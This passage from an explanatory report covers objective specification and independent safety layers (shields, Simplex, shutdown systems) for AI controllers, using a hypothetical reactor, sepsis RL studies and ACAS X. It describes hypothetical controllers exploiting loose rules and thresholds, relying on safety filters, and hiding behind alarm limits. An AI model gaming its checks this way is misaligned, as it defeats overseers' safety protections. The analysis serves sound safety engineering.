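The forum granted a one-year extension in June 2026. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the group later discussed a revised draft to fix structural problems and separate core concepts from specific ways of implementing them. The work therefore does not yet require carmakers to provide evidence about an AI system's objective.

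## Can the objective be written so that safety is not traded away?

Neither the functional safety standards nor the newer documents on AI give engineers a method for writing a safe objective. A fixed penalty for each dangerous event is the simplest approach, but high enough profits can outweigh it. Researchers have developed several alternatives, each of which would give the reactor's controller a different instruction.

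| Approach | Instruction to the reactor's controller |
|---|---|
| Penalty | Maximise earnings minus €5 million per excursion |
| Limit on expected cost | Maximise earnings with at most 0.1 expected excursions a year |
| Strict priority | Minimise excursions, and use earnings only to break ties |
| Rule in temporal logic | When the cooling pump slows, switch to A within 60 seconds and stay there until it recovers |
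| Learned objective | Maximise a score fitted to operators' judgements of past runs |

### A limit on expected excursions

Reinforcement learning usually models a task as a Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, a reward, and the probability that each action leads from one state to another. A constrained Markov decision process adds a second running total, called the cost, and a limit $d$ on its expected value:

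$$\max_\pi J_R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) \le d$$

Here $J_R$ is the expected total reward of policy $\pi$ and $J_C$ is its expected total cost. For the reactor, the reward is earnings and the cost is the number of excursions in a year. The tolerable rupture rate allows 0.1 excursions a year, so $d = 0.1$.

Suppose the controller spends a share $x$ of the year at setting B and the rest at A. It earns $8 + 1.6x$ million euros and causes $0.02 + 0.38x$ excursions. Earnings rise with $x$, so the best policy increases $x$ until it reaches the limit:

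$$x = \frac{0.1 - 0.02}{0.38} \approx 0.21$$

The controller runs B about 21% of the time, or roughly 1,680 hours a year. It earns €8.34 million, about €340,000 more than it would by running A all year, and uses all the allowed excursions.

The usual way to solve such a problem is to charge a price $\lambda$, the Lagrange multiplier, for each excursion above the limit:

$$L = 8 + 1.6x - \lambda(0.02 + 0.38x - 0.1)$$

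At the best mixture, a small change in $x$ makes no difference to $L$, so $1.6 - 0.38\lambda = 0$ and $\lambda \approx 4.2$. The multiplier is therefore €4.2 million per excursion, the same as the break-even penalty between A and B. It also measures what the limit costs the owners, who would earn about €42,000 more if they were allowed another 0.01 excursions a year.

A fixed penalty of €4.2 million would not produce the same behaviour. At exactly that penalty, every mixture of A and B has the same score, so the objective does not favour 21%. At any other penalty, the controller runs a single setting all year. Training algorithms for constrained problems therefore keep adjusting the multiplier, raising it when their estimate of the constrained quantity is above the limit and lowering it when the estimate is below.

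This adjustment keeps the controller within the limit when prices change. If earnings at both settings rise by a quarter, the multiplier rises to about €5.3 million and the controller still runs B 21% of the time. With a fixed penalty of €5 million, it would run B all year. Similarly, a limit on discomfort would have ruled out switching off the heating in the simulated Brussels house, however little weight the objective gave to comfort.

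But a limit does not reward the controller for staying below it. If the reactor ran at A all year, it would have a fifth as many excursions. Owners who think €340,000 does not justify five times as many ruptures have to set $d$ below 0.1, which is only the most they can tolerate.

Enforcing the limit also requires a good estimate of excursions. With the simulator that underestimates excursions at B by a factor of ten, the controller would run B all year and still appear to meet the limit.

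### Why a limit on the average does not bound each run

Even with a perfect simulator, $d$ limits only the average over many runs. At 0.1 excursions a year, the reactor would average one per decade, but about one decade in four would contain two or more.

A policy can also distribute the risk unevenly. Suppose one policy controls 100 identical reactors and runs 21 at B and 79 at A all year. The average is just under 0.1 excursions per reactor per year, so the policy meets the limit. But people who work at the 21 plants face four times the tolerable rupture rate. A treatment policy could likewise meet an average limit across a hospital while repeatedly harming one group of patients.

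Engineers can set a separate limit for each plant or group of patients. They can also limit the probability that a run exceeds a given level of harm, or the average harm in the worst few percent of runs (conditional value at risk). These limits need much more data about rare events, because the worst 1% of 1,000 simulated runs is only ten runs.

### Strict priority

Under strict priority, a controller compares policies on safety first and considers earnings only when two policies are equally safe. If A and B are the only options, the reactor always runs at A. If the controller can also stop the reactor, it will do so permanently, because a stopped reactor has no excursions. The Flight Safety Foundation quotes Castle, a developer of the aircraft collision-avoidance system ACAS X, making a similar point. Designers could build a "perfectly safe system" that alerted pilots all the time, but the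 system also has to be usable.

One solution is to treat all policies below a threshold as equally safe. With a threshold of 0.1 excursions a year, the controller again runs B 21% of the time. This rule differs from a constraint only when no policy can meet the threshold. Suppose a new feedstock raises excursions to 0.15 a year at A and 3 at B, and the plant cannot stop. The constrained problem then has no solution, so the controller's behaviour depends on how its programmers handled that case. Under strict priority, the controller picks A, the less dangerous setting.

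### Rules in temporal logic

Temporal logic is a notation for rules about the order and timing of events. The rule about the cooling pump could be written as

$$\mathbf{G}\big(\text{slow} \rightarrow \mathbf{F}_{\le 60\text{ s}}\,(\text{A}\ \mathbf{U}\ \text{recovered})\big)$$

where $\mathbf{G}$ means "at all times", $\mathbf{F}_{\le 60\text{ s}}$ means "at some point in the next 60 seconds" and $\mathbf{U}$ means "until". Unlike a limit on an average, the rule applies to every run, and an engineer can check it against a single record from the plant.

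A rule can also supply a score for training. If the rule allows 60 seconds to switch to A, a controller that switches after 45 seconds has a margin of 15 seconds, and the training algorithm can reward larger margins. Alternatively, a separate component called a shield can block commands that would break the rule.

A controller can exploit a badly written rule just as it can exploit a badly chosen reward. If the rule required only a switch to A within 60 seconds, the controller could select A for one second and then return to B. The "until" clause prevents this, but the rule still covers only excursions that start with a slow pump. Engineers would have to show separately that following the rule keeps the total below 0.1 a year and that 60 seconds is fast enough.

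### Objectives learned from human judgements

When people can't write down what they want, they may still be able to recognise it. In preference learning, they compare pairs of runs, and an algorithm fits a score $G$ that explains their choices. A common model gives the probability that somebody prefers run 1 to run 2 as

$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(G_1 - G_2)}}$$

If people prefer run 1 in nine comparisons out of ten, the fitted gap between the scores is $\ln 9$, or about 2.2 points.

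The result depends on what people see. Suppose operators compare one-year records from the reactor. In about two thirds of years at B, no excursion occurs and the record shows only an extra €1.6 million. Operators who judge by recorded outcomes would prefer B in most comparisons, so a score based on the setting alone would favour B. The same operators might all prefer A if they saw the expected rupture rates.

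An algorithm can instead infer an objective from how people behave. Operators who always run the reactor at A are acting as if an excursion cost more than €4.2 million, but their behaviour doesn't show how much more. Penalties of €5 million and €50 million fit the records equally well, but only the €50 million penalty would keep a controller at A if earnings rose by a quarter.

Researchers are trying to learn medical objectives in similar ways. *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* (2026), for example, uses written accounts of patients' care.

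### Sudden dose changes in sepsis treatment

Sepsis is life-threatening organ failure caused by the body's response to an infection. Doctors treat the low blood pressure it causes with intravenous fluids and vasopressors, which narrow blood vessels. Nobody has established the best doses, so several groups have used reinforcement learning to look for them in hospital records.

*Safety-Driven Design of Machine Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Jia, Lawton and colleagues, 2021) adapted a published sepsis treatment system that chose among five levels of fluid and five of vasopressor. The reward was +15 if the patient was alive after 90 days and −15 if not, with smaller intermediate rewards for better organ function and lower blood lactate, a sign that tissues are getting enough oxygen. The reward did not depend on how abruptly the dose changed.

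The team of two safety engineers, an intensive-care consultant and two machine learning engineers began with a hazard analysis. They used a variant of HAZOP designed for information flows, with guide words such as "omission", "late" and "incorrect". One of the six hazards they found was a sudden change in vasopressor dose. A sharp drop can cause dangerously low blood pressure, and a sharp rise can cause high blood pressure or an abnormal heart rhythm.

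They traced this hazard to 19 possible causes, from a kinked drip line to a coarse reward function. They then required the system's sudden dose changes to be "close to clinician practice", and counted how many of 2,160 test patients would have had their dose change by more than 0.75 micrograms per kilogram per minute in one step. Doctors usually consider a total dose above 0.5 to be high.

The original policy failed badly, so the team made two changes. They gave the model a new input, the change from the patient's previous dose, and added a penalty to the cost function used in training:

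$$\lambda_2 \max(|V_{\text{change}}| - 0.75,\ 0)$$

Here $V_{\text{change}}$ is the recommended dose minus the previous one, and $\lambda_2$ sets the size of the penalty. The table combines the rates of sudden change with figures from *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Jia, Burden and colleagues, 2020), an earlier paper on the same modification. The last column gives the total reward estimated from a model fitted to the records.

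| Policy | Patients with a sudden change | Time on vasopressors | Estimated value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 60 (3%) | 15% | 7.16 |
| Original | 756 (35%) | 38% | 10.9 |
| Modified | 170 (8%) | 24% | 8.07 |

The two changes removed more than three quarters of the sudden jumps, but also about three quarters of the original policy's estimated advantage over clinicians. That advantage may not have been real, because the team did not test any of the policies on patients and the estimate left out the harm from sudden changes.

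Jia and colleagues concluded that the modified policy met their requirement, although its rate was still nearly three times the clinicians'. They set no numerical limit for "close to" clinician practice, so another team could have reached the opposite conclusion from the same data.

The threshold also left a possible loophole. Using the median dose at each level, going from no vasopressor to the highest level changes the dose by 0.786 and incurs the penalty, while going from the lowest non-zero level to the highest changes it by 0.746 and does not. The 2020 paper describes the new recommendations as much smoother overall, so the policy may not have exploited this, but the published rates count only changes above 0.75 and would not include such a jump.

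### Later work on the AI Clinician

The group behind the published system had also built the AI Clinician, a better-known system for the same treatment decisions. In *Rewards and reprimands* (2022), a University of York blog post, two of its developers describe a hazard that Jia identified. The system had no hard-coded rules to prevent obviously dangerous decisions.

In *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (2022), Festor, Jia and colleagues used penalties instead of such rules. They defined four unsafe decisions, such as giving the maximum dose of vasopressor to a patient with high blood pressure. They then subtracted 30 points from the reward for each one and retrained the system. They found the 30-point figure by trial and error.

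| | Unsafe decisions out of 984,269 |
|---|---|
| Clinicians | 21,489 |
| Original AI Clinician | 20,079 |
| Retrained AI Clinician | 18,929 |

The retrained system made 12% fewer unsafe decisions than clinicians did, but only 6% fewer than the original system. A rule that blocked the four decisions would have removed all the unsafe decisions, at least as the team defined them.

Such a rule may itself be misspecified, however, and could do harm. One of the four unsafe decisions was to give a patient with low blood pressure no vasopressor and little or no fluid, yet clinicians did this in 54% of such cases. Some may have made a mistake, but others may have judged that the patient was otherwise well, or was dying and should not have further treatment. A rule could also harm some patients with bleeding around the brain, who need unusually high blood pressure.

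Festor and colleagues argue that their results show little trade-off between safety and performance. The policy's estimated value fell only from 99.5 to 90, compared with 0 for clinicians, and some of the fall came from the new penalties. The relative loss in the 2020 study was much larger. The two studies used different rewards and algorithms, and neither measured whether patients would have lived longer, so they don't settle the question.

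In both designs, a doctor makes the final decision. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) tested this safeguard with 38 intensive-care doctors and a patient mannequin. The doctors stopped 83% of unsafe recommendations, or 92% counting the times they asked a senior colleague for help. They also stopped 29% of the safe ones. The researchers wrote the recommendations themselves and made the unsafe ones extreme, so doctors might miss more of a real system's subtler errors.

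The AI Clinician may also work poorly outside intensive care. *Beyond Prediction* (2025), a survey of reinforcement learning in healthcare, reports a study of the system's use in emergency departments. Fewer than 1% of patients in that study had complete data by the sixth hour.

### From penalties to limits, 2025–2026

Sepsis research increasingly treats safety as a separate quantity. *Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies* (2025) combines limits on vital signs with a "guardian" that keeps the policy within situations found in clinical records. The guardian serves a similar purpose to the penalty Laidlaw and colleagues used to keep agents near a reference policy. The rationale is also the same, as risk estimates are least reliable in situations doctors have rarely recorded.

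Two papers from June 2026 show that a limit can be as hard to choose as a penalty. *A Unified Benchmark for Dynamic Medical Treatment Reinforcement Learning* adds a safety cost because the reward alone may not penalise hazardous states enough. It counts a violation when blood lactate rises above 4.0 mmol/L, when oxygen saturation falls below 88%, or when the vasopressor dose is too high. *Interaction-Limited Safe Continuous-Time RL for Dynamical Medical Treatment* also limits lactate, but sets the threshold at 8.5 mmol/L to avoid restricting treatment too much. A lactate of 6 mmol/L would violate the first limit but not the second.

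Writing safety as a limit rather than a penalty does make such disagreements easier to see. A doctor can say whether a lactate of 6 is acceptable, but would struggle to say whether a penalty should be 30 points or 40.

None of this justifies letting a system treat sepsis without supervision. The review *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* finds that most of the evidence for AI-guided fluid treatment still comes from past records, and concludes that unsupervised use would need stronger evidence.

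### How ACAS X got its cost function

Aviation has taken a system based on an optimised objective much further. The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which large airliners must carry, tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. Its designers instead wrote its behaviour as a large set of rules. These were difficult to change, and one revision with only a few changes took nearly six years. The rules also produced many needless alerts in busy airspace.

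The designers of its successor, ACAS X, wrote a cost function and let a computer derive the behaviour. As Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos (2012), in *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, explain, a near collision has a large cost, and an alert has a small one. Reversing an instruction or demanding a steeper climb also costs something. The computer works backwards from the moment of a possible collision and calculates the expected cost of each action $a$ in each state $s$:

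$$Q(s,a) = c(s,a) + \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, \min_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

Here $c$ is the immediate cost and $P$ is the probability that the action leads to state $s'$. The results go into a table. Once a second, the onboard system estimates where both aircraft are, looks up each action's expected cost and picks the action with the lowest.

Suppose, with invented figures, that the penalty is 1,000 points for a collision and 1 point for an alert. The chance of a collision is 0.5% without an alert and 0.1% with an alert telling the pilot to climb. The expected penalty is 5 points without the alert and 2 with it, so the system issues the alert. If the penalty for an alert were 5 points, the expected penalty with the alert would be 6, and the system would not issue it. By choosing the weights, the designers therefore decide how much collision risk to accept to spare pilots an alert.

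*Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System* (Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson, 2013) describes nine rounds of tuning over 15 months. The team simulated millions of encounters from a model based on radar data, along with more than 100,000 real encounters from busy airports. They aimed to match or beat TCAS on every measure.

| Measure | First version compared with TCAS | Ninth version compared with TCAS |
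|---|---|---|
| Risk of near collision | Substantially lower | 59% lower |
| Reversed instructions | Nearly five times as many | About two thirds fewer |
| Instructions to cross the other aircraft's altitude | 54% more | 53% fewer |
| Disruptive instructions to climb or descend | More | 28% fewer |

The first version would have passed a test of collision risk alone. Yet in one encounter it reversed its instructions ten times in 21 seconds and still failed to resolve the conflict. The cost function's penalty for reversals was too small. The team increased it and made it infinite for any second reversal in the same encounter, which effectively prohibited one.

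Strict rules can also be wrong. In 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen, Germany, after one crew followed air traffic control instead of TCAS. According to Kochenderfer and colleagues, TCAS could have prevented the collision by reversing its instruction to the other crew, but its logic did not allow that. ACAS X permits one reversal, but a rare encounter could require a second.

Holland and colleagues tuned the weights by trial and error, which Knox and colleagues treat as a warning sign in objectives for driving. But they also measured safety, disruption and pilots' acceptance separately, so they could detect a version that scored well on its own cost function and behaved badly. They also examined hundreds of encounters by hand. The ninth version remained slightly worse than TCAS on one measure, strengthening its instructions 6% more often because it started with milder ones.

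Some requirements did not fit the original formulation. Katz, Moss and colleagues (2025), in *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, report that the designers add penalties that apply during flight, for example to discourage instructions to descend at low altitude. ACAS X has since become an international standard. Katz and colleagues are more cautious about deep reinforcement learning, which could avoid dividing the possible situations into a finite table. They say such methods are often brittle and need careful tuning to be safe.

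ACAS X had advantages that few industrial controllers share. It chooses from a short list of instructions, and its designers had months of radar records and a baseline to beat on each measure, TCAS. The reactor's engineers have a numerical limit on ruptures, but they may have no comparable record of excursions at setting B.

### What formal analysis of ACAS X found

An optimised table can score well on average against its objective and still give bad advice in particular situations. To look for such situations, *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* models the motion of two aircraft mathematically and proves in which positions each instruction is safe, provided that the pilot follows it and certain other assumptions hold. It then compares these safe regions with the advice of the ACAS X version in development at the time, and reports that some of the advice conflicted with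 the safety theorem.

The proof and the table can conflict even when the designers chose suitable weights. The proof requires an instruction to work for every movement the assumptions allow, while the table minimises the average cost over likely movements. The optimiser may therefore allow a dangerous outcome in an encounter with a very low assigned probability in order to avoid many needless alerts elsewhere. Designers who find this unacceptable can change the cost function or add a rule for that situation.

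The proofs also depend on their assumptions. Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer (2021), in *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X*, point out that earlier analyses severely restricted how the other aircraft could manoeuvre, which limits what those analyses guarantee in real airspace. Their paper instead models the encounter as a game, so that the proof can account for the other pilot's choices.

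## Can an independent safety layer contain a controller with a wrong objective?

When engineers can't be sure an AI's objective is right, they usually let the AI optimise it anyway and install separate, simpler equipment to enforce the limits. The reactor's automatic shutdown, for example, compares a pressure reading with a threshold. It doesn't use earnings, so a badly chosen penalty in the controller's objective cannot stop it from acting. But a shutdown system has its own failure rate, and it covers only the hazards its designers foresaw.

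### Safety instrumented systems

In process plants, the separate equipment is a safety instrumented system. *Safety Instrumented Systems* (Lundteigen, 2026) describes its three parts: sensors, a logic solver that compares their readings with preset thresholds, and final elements such as valves and pumps. When the pressure in a tank passes the "high-high" threshold, the logic solver typically cuts power to a solenoid, and a shutdown valve closes. Passing the lower "high" threshold only sounds an alarm. Designers make the devices fail-safe where they can, so that a loss of power also closes the valve.

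Large plants have several such systems. One may stop a single pump or vessel, while another cuts the main power to the whole site. Each needs its own sensors, logic and final elements to be fully independent. Lundteigen reports that two systems sometimes share a shutdown valve and have only separate solenoids. If that valve jams, both systems are disabled.

A simple independent safety layer is a good defence against a wrong objective because it is easy to test. An engineer can feed it a high reading and check that it closes the valve, whatever the AI controller is trying to maximise.

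### Using up the shutdown

If demands are rare, the rupture rate $H$ is roughly the number of demands a year, $D$, multiplied by the shutdown's probability of failing on demand (PFD):

$$H \approx D \times \text{PFD}$$

For the reactor, this gives 0.0001 ruptures a year at setting A and 0.002 at B, against the limit of 0.0005. The shutdown is the same at both settings and works as well as its designers promised. At A, the plant had five times as much protection as it needed. The optimiser's move to B gained €1.6 million a year, but it used up that reserve and raised the rupture rate to four times the limit.

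The product overstates the danger when demands are frequent. King's *SIL Determination and High Demand Mode* gives the example of a shutdown that fails dangerously once in 25 years, is tested every year and faces 100 demands a year. The product is then two accidents a year, which is impossible because an accident needs a failed shutdown and the shutdown fails only once in 25 years.

Let $\lambda$ be the number of dangerous failures a year and $T$ the time between tests in years. A hidden fault lasts half a test interval on average, so the PFD is about $\lambda T/2$. King's formula for a simple, single-channel shutdown is

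$$H = \lambda\left(1 - e^{-DT/2}\right)$$

Suppose the reactor's shutdown fails dangerously once a century and staff test it every year, which gives the PFD of 0.005.

| Excursions a year | Ruptures a year, by multiplying | Ruptures a year, by King's formula |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| 0.4 | 0.002 | 0.0018 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.0063 |
| 20 | 0.1 | 0.01 |

Above one demand a year, IEC 61508 therefore stops using the PFD and rates a safety function by its dangerous failures per hour. The process-industry standard, IEC 61511, permits either measure at these demand rates and doesn't explain how to choose, as Lundteigen, Håbrekke and Lee (2025) point out in *Whitepaper on the topic of how to manage safety instrumented functions*. Even without AI, safety functions with more than one demand a year are not very rare, making up between 1% and 10% of the total in five sets of process-industry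 projects that King examined.

The last row of the table also shows that however often a terrible objective leads the controller to cause excursions, ruptures can't exceed the shutdown's own failure rate of 0.01 a year. That is 20 times the tolerable rate. A shutdown that failed dangerously only once in 2,000 years would keep ruptures within the limit at any excursion rate, but it would have to meet SIL 3, the second-highest integrity level.

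More frequent testing is cheaper. If staff tested the existing shutdown every three months, its PFD would fall to 0.00125, just low enough for setting B. This works only for modest increases in demand. In a flare system that Lundteigen and colleagues analysed, two demands a year required about four tests a year, and 20 demands required 36. With a risk limit ten times stricter, 20 demands a year required 359 tests. The researchers consider testing that often unrealistic, partly because the tests would wear out the equipment.

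### Switching to a trusted controller

Engineers can also intervene before the pressure reaches the shutdown threshold. The Simplex architecture does this with three components, which *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes as a high-performance controller that nobody fully trusts, a simple safe controller, and a monitor that switches between them. The inventors of Simplex wanted a safe way to test new controllers on safety-critical equipment. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) explains that the safe controller only has to keep the system safe and doesn't have to do everything the other controller does.

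For the reactor, the monitor could watch the cooling pump and hand over to a simple controller that always selects A when the pump slows. Suppose that slow pumps cause all the excursions at B and the handover works nine times in ten. The rupture rate becomes

$$0.4 \times 0.1 \times 0.005 = 0.0002 \text{ a year}$$

which is within the limit. Unlike the same factor in the layers of protection analysis, the 0.1 does not depend on the AI controller choosing to switch. The monitor makes the switch regardless of what the objective favours, although tests would have to confirm how often the handover works.

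The monitor also has to act in time. If the pressure rises by 0.2 bar a minute after the pump slows, and setting A takes three minutes to stop the rise, the handover must happen at least 0.6 bar below the shutdown threshold. Engineers therefore have to work out the states from which the safe controller can recover, known as its region of attraction. According to *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026), a loose estimate of this region limits how much freedom the high-performance controller can have. An overcautious monitor would repeatedly take control from the AI unnecessarily, and the plant would lose most of the AI's benefits.

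### Shields and control barrier functions

A shield, or safety filter, corrects individual commands while the AI continues to control the plant. *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026) divides a typical filter into a monitor that measures the safety margin, a fallback policy, and a mechanism that decides when and how to apply the fallback. If the reactor's controller selects B while a pump is slow, the shield sends A to the plant instead, but the controller can select B again a moment later.

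When commands vary continuously, the shield needs a rule for how far to correct them. Control barrier functions supply one. Let $x$ be the state of the plant and $u$ the command, with the plant changing as $\dot{x} = f(x) + g(x)u$. Engineers choose a function $h(x)$ that is positive inside the safe region and zero at its edge, so that $h$ measures the remaining margin. It is a control barrier function if, in every safe state, at least one available command satisfies

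$$\nabla h(x) \cdot \big(f(x) + g(x)u\big) \ge -\alpha\big(h(x)\big)$$

The left side is the rate at which the margin changes. On the right, $\alpha$ is an increasing function with $\alpha(0) = 0$. The inequality therefore lets the margin shrink quickly while it is large, more slowly as it gets smaller, and not at all once it reaches zero. At each step, the filter takes the commands that satisfy the inequality and sends the plant the one closest to the AI's choice.

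Take a vessel with a limit of 10 bar. The margin is $h = 10 - p$, where $p$ is the pressure, and suppose the engineers choose $\alpha(h) = 0.1h$ per minute. The inequality becomes

$$\dot{p} \le 0.1\,(10 - p)$$

The pressure is allowed to rise by up to 0.1 bar a minute at 9 bar, by up to 0.01 bar a minute at 9.9 bar, and not at all at 10 bar. A higher product price does not change these limits, which is an advantage over a penalty.

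But the controller can hold the vessel at 9.9 bar all year, since the inequality never requires it to lower the pressure. ISO/IEC TR 5469 makes this point about barrier functions and describes using them to trigger a switch to a conventional controller that steers the plant away from the limit. The guarantee also depends on the model in $f$ and $g$. If the model leaves out slow cooling pumps, a pump fault that adds 0.5 bar could take the vessel from 9.9 to 10.4 bar while the filter calculates that the pressure is within its limit.

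### Restricting what the AI may do

The simplest restriction is to remove setting B from the controller's options. The controller then cannot cause B's excursions, whatever its objective. The owners lose €1.6 million a year, but they do not need a model of the pressure or a monitor that acts in time.

ISO/IEC warn that simple limits on an AI's output may constrain it so much that it just imitates the limiter, and the plant then gains nothing from the AI.

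As well as limiting the AI's commands, a company can limit the conditions in which it runs, for example by letting it control the reactor only with familiar feedstocks. This requires a way to recognise unfamiliar ones. The National Academies caution that a detector based on machine learning will make mistakes, and that its designers cannot check before deployment whether their test cases represent the unexpected conditions it will meet. Testing each feedstock in a laboratory and checking it against an approved list would be slower but more dependable.

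### What recent tests found

Recent measurements come mostly from small simulated tasks, and the results are good where a reliable backup exists. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026), one task was to balance a pole on a moving cart. The shielded controller stayed safe with an estimated probability of 1.000, compared with 0.910 for PPO-Lagrangian, a training method that applies an adjustable penalty to violations. Another constrained training method also reached 1.000, so this task could be made safe without a shield.

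The same shield was much less useful on a simulated hopping robot. It intervened at every step, so the robot was perfectly safe but the learned controller never controlled it. The paper attributes this kind of result to the quality of the backup controller and the limited range of states in which that controller has been proved safe. A plant owner who saw only the safety score could wrongly conclude that the AI was working well.

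Two other studies examined shields during training. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that an agent in a grid world with lava tiles committed few violations with a shield. Without one, the agent learned to score reasonably well but kept entering the lava. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested shields that must learn how the environment works, running each of 21 configurations 100 times. In most environments, these shields allowed about as many violations as an ideal shield with full knowledge. Scores dropped when the shield first updated, then recovered as the agent adapted.

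The region-of-attraction study tested Simplex on a path-following mobile robot, first in simulation and then physically. Simplex kept the robot safe when the researchers deliberately introduced faults.

None of these results comes from a process plant, and they mostly measure whether the system stayed safe. When the controller has a wrong objective, how often the safety layer intervenes matters as much, because each real shutdown has some chance of failing.

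### Does the AI learn to lean on the layer?

Training an AI with its safety layer switched on could make interventions either rarer or more common. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that an agent trained behind a filter can still reach the best policy that satisfies the safety constraints, provided the filter prevents every violation and intervenes as little as possible. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) argues that robots trained and deployed with the same filter learn to avoid unnecessary overrides because they experience the consequences of each one.

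However, the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a policy trained this way may come to rely on the filter. It suggests adding the filter's corrections to the training objective so that the policy learns to propose safe actions itself.

Which of these happens depends largely on how much an intervention reduces the AI's reward. Suppose the reactor's controller trains in a simulator where the shutdown always works, and each shutdown costs €1 million in lost product and restarting. That is well below the break-even cost of €4.2 million, so the controller still picks B. No rupture ever occurs in training, and the controller learns to treat shutdowns as an operating expense.

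A company also cannot safely remove the layer after years of good behaviour. The safety guarantee applies to the corrected commands, and *Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning* (2026) notes that it does not extend to the policy itself. Uber's test car in Tempe was driving without such a layer because Volvo's own emergency braking was switched off.

### Hazards the layer cannot stop

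**Unspecified hazards.** A high-pressure trip does not respond to toxic emissions. If the reactor's objective omits emissions and the designers of the shutdown also overlooked them, the controller can raise emissions without triggering a shutdown. Control barrier functions have the same weakness, because whoever chooses $h$ can also miss a hazard. A limit is usually easier to write than a complete objective, but the people who write them may overlook the same hazards.

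**Shared sensors.** Multiplying the excursion rate by the PFD assumes that whatever caused the excursion does not also disable the shutdown. Suppose the controller and the shutdown share a pressure gauge that drifts low once in 1,000 years. The controller raises the true pressure to compensate, and the shutdown does not trip because it receives the same low reading. If every such drift causes a rupture, then even at setting A this adds 0.001 ruptures a year, twice the tolerable rate.

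Practice varies on whether a safety layer has its own inputs. The ISO 13577 series for industrial furnaces, in an excerpt published by nlfnorm.cz, requires the protective system's sensors to be independent of process control. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (2026) describes a design in which an AI and an independent emergency shutdown receive the same inputs. That AI only informs the operators, so the danger is smaller than if it moved valves. Adding a second copy of the same equipment would not necessarily help. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) explains that redundant systems remain vulnerable to shared design errors, which is why Simplex uses a different, simpler backup.

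A shutdown protects a plant only if the plant is safe when stopped. Lundteigen lists several cases where stopping is the wrong response. Some chemical processes must continue until the reaction is complete, because the reaction may otherwise run away. A nuclear plant has to keep its cooling water moving, and an aircraft has to fly on to an airport. Robots can pose the same problem on a smaller scale. In *Physical AI Safety*, Gill-Lakhowal (2026) observes that stopping a physical action midway can create new risks, and recommends testing a robot by withdrawing, at random moments, its permission to act.

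Even where stopping is usually safe, each emergency stop may carry some risk. If one stop in 1,000 injured somebody, a reactor at B would injure 20 times as many people through its stops as one at A, even if every shutdown worked.

### Monitoring the demand rate

Since the optimiser can use up the shutdown's protection, the obvious remedy is to count the demands on it. The safety consultancy exida reports in *Validating SIS Performance Assumptions* that IEC 61511 requires users to compare actual performance with the design assumptions periodically, and expects them to monitor demand rates as part of this. In Norway, SINTEF's *Guideline for follow-up of Safety Instrumented Systems (SIS) in the operating phase* (2023) sets out good practice for monitoring these systems. Lundteigen and Kvam (2025) present a procedure based on the guideline that tracks both the demand rate and equipment failures.

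Counting shutdowns is slow, however. At setting B, the first excursion occurs after two and a half years on average, and the second after five years. Over five years at B, the chance of a rupture is about 1%.

A second exida paper, *The Unverifiable Demand Rate*, warns that designers currently cannot confirm their assumed demand rate before a plant starts up. If the true rate is higher, the accident rate can reach almost ten times the tolerable limit, even though the shutdown meets its specification. exida recommends a minimum assumed rate, such as one demand every ten years. The reactor's shutdown would just meet the tolerable limit at that rate, because $0.1 \times 0.005 = 0.0005$. The minimum would protect the owners from an optimistic estimate at A, but not from a controller that chose B.

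Counting a more frequent warning sign gives a faster answer. Suppose the pressure crosses the lower alarm threshold 50 times as often as it reaches the shutdown threshold, which means one alarm a year at A and 20 at B. After three months at B, the operators would expect five alarms, which would almost never happen at A. The count is useful only if somebody has the authority to withdraw setting B when the count gets too high. The count also needs to stay out of the controller's objective, because a controller penalized for alarms might learn to hold the pressure just below the alarm threshold, and the operators would lose their warning.

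### Should companies rely on outer layers?

Christian Agrell, who directs the AI research programme at the Norwegian assurance company DNV, argues for outer safety layers in a Digi.no opinion piece, *Vi må bygge systemer som tåler at KI feiler* ("We must build systems that tolerate AI failing", 2026). Agrell writes that industry cannot wait for AI to become faultless or fully predictable, and doesn't need to explain every calculation inside a model to judge whether a particular use is acceptable. Safety engineers have always assumed that people and components will fail, and have built barriers to stop a single failure from causing an accident.

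Agrell's example is an autonomous ship that misreads its surroundings and chooses a course that makes a collision more likely. Independent monitoring, fixed limits, human override or an automatic intervention should catch the mistake. Agrell adds that companies that delay adopting AI may fall behind competitors that use it to work more efficiently.

A robot project by the German research institute Fraunhofer IKS for the Japanese company Hitachi offers some support. *Sicherheitsarchitektur für KI-Komponenten in der Produktion* (Fraunhofer IKS, 2026) describes the AI Safety Envelope, a set of safeguards that protected, monitored and checked a learned controller while it ran. The controller had learned by reinforcement learning to move a workpiece with a simulated robot arm, while a worker entered the shared space in various ways. In tests covering 10,000 simulated scenarios, every safeguard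 increased the share that ended safely, and all of them together worked better than any one alone. The envelope also stepped in during some scenarios that the robot would have completed safely by itself, but Fraunhofer IKS judged the lost productivity acceptable. The accompanying paper, *Architectural Mitigation of Control AI Risk Factors for Safe Human-Robot-Collaboration* (Kreutz, Beck and colleagues, 2026), also concludes that the safeguards were effective in simulation.

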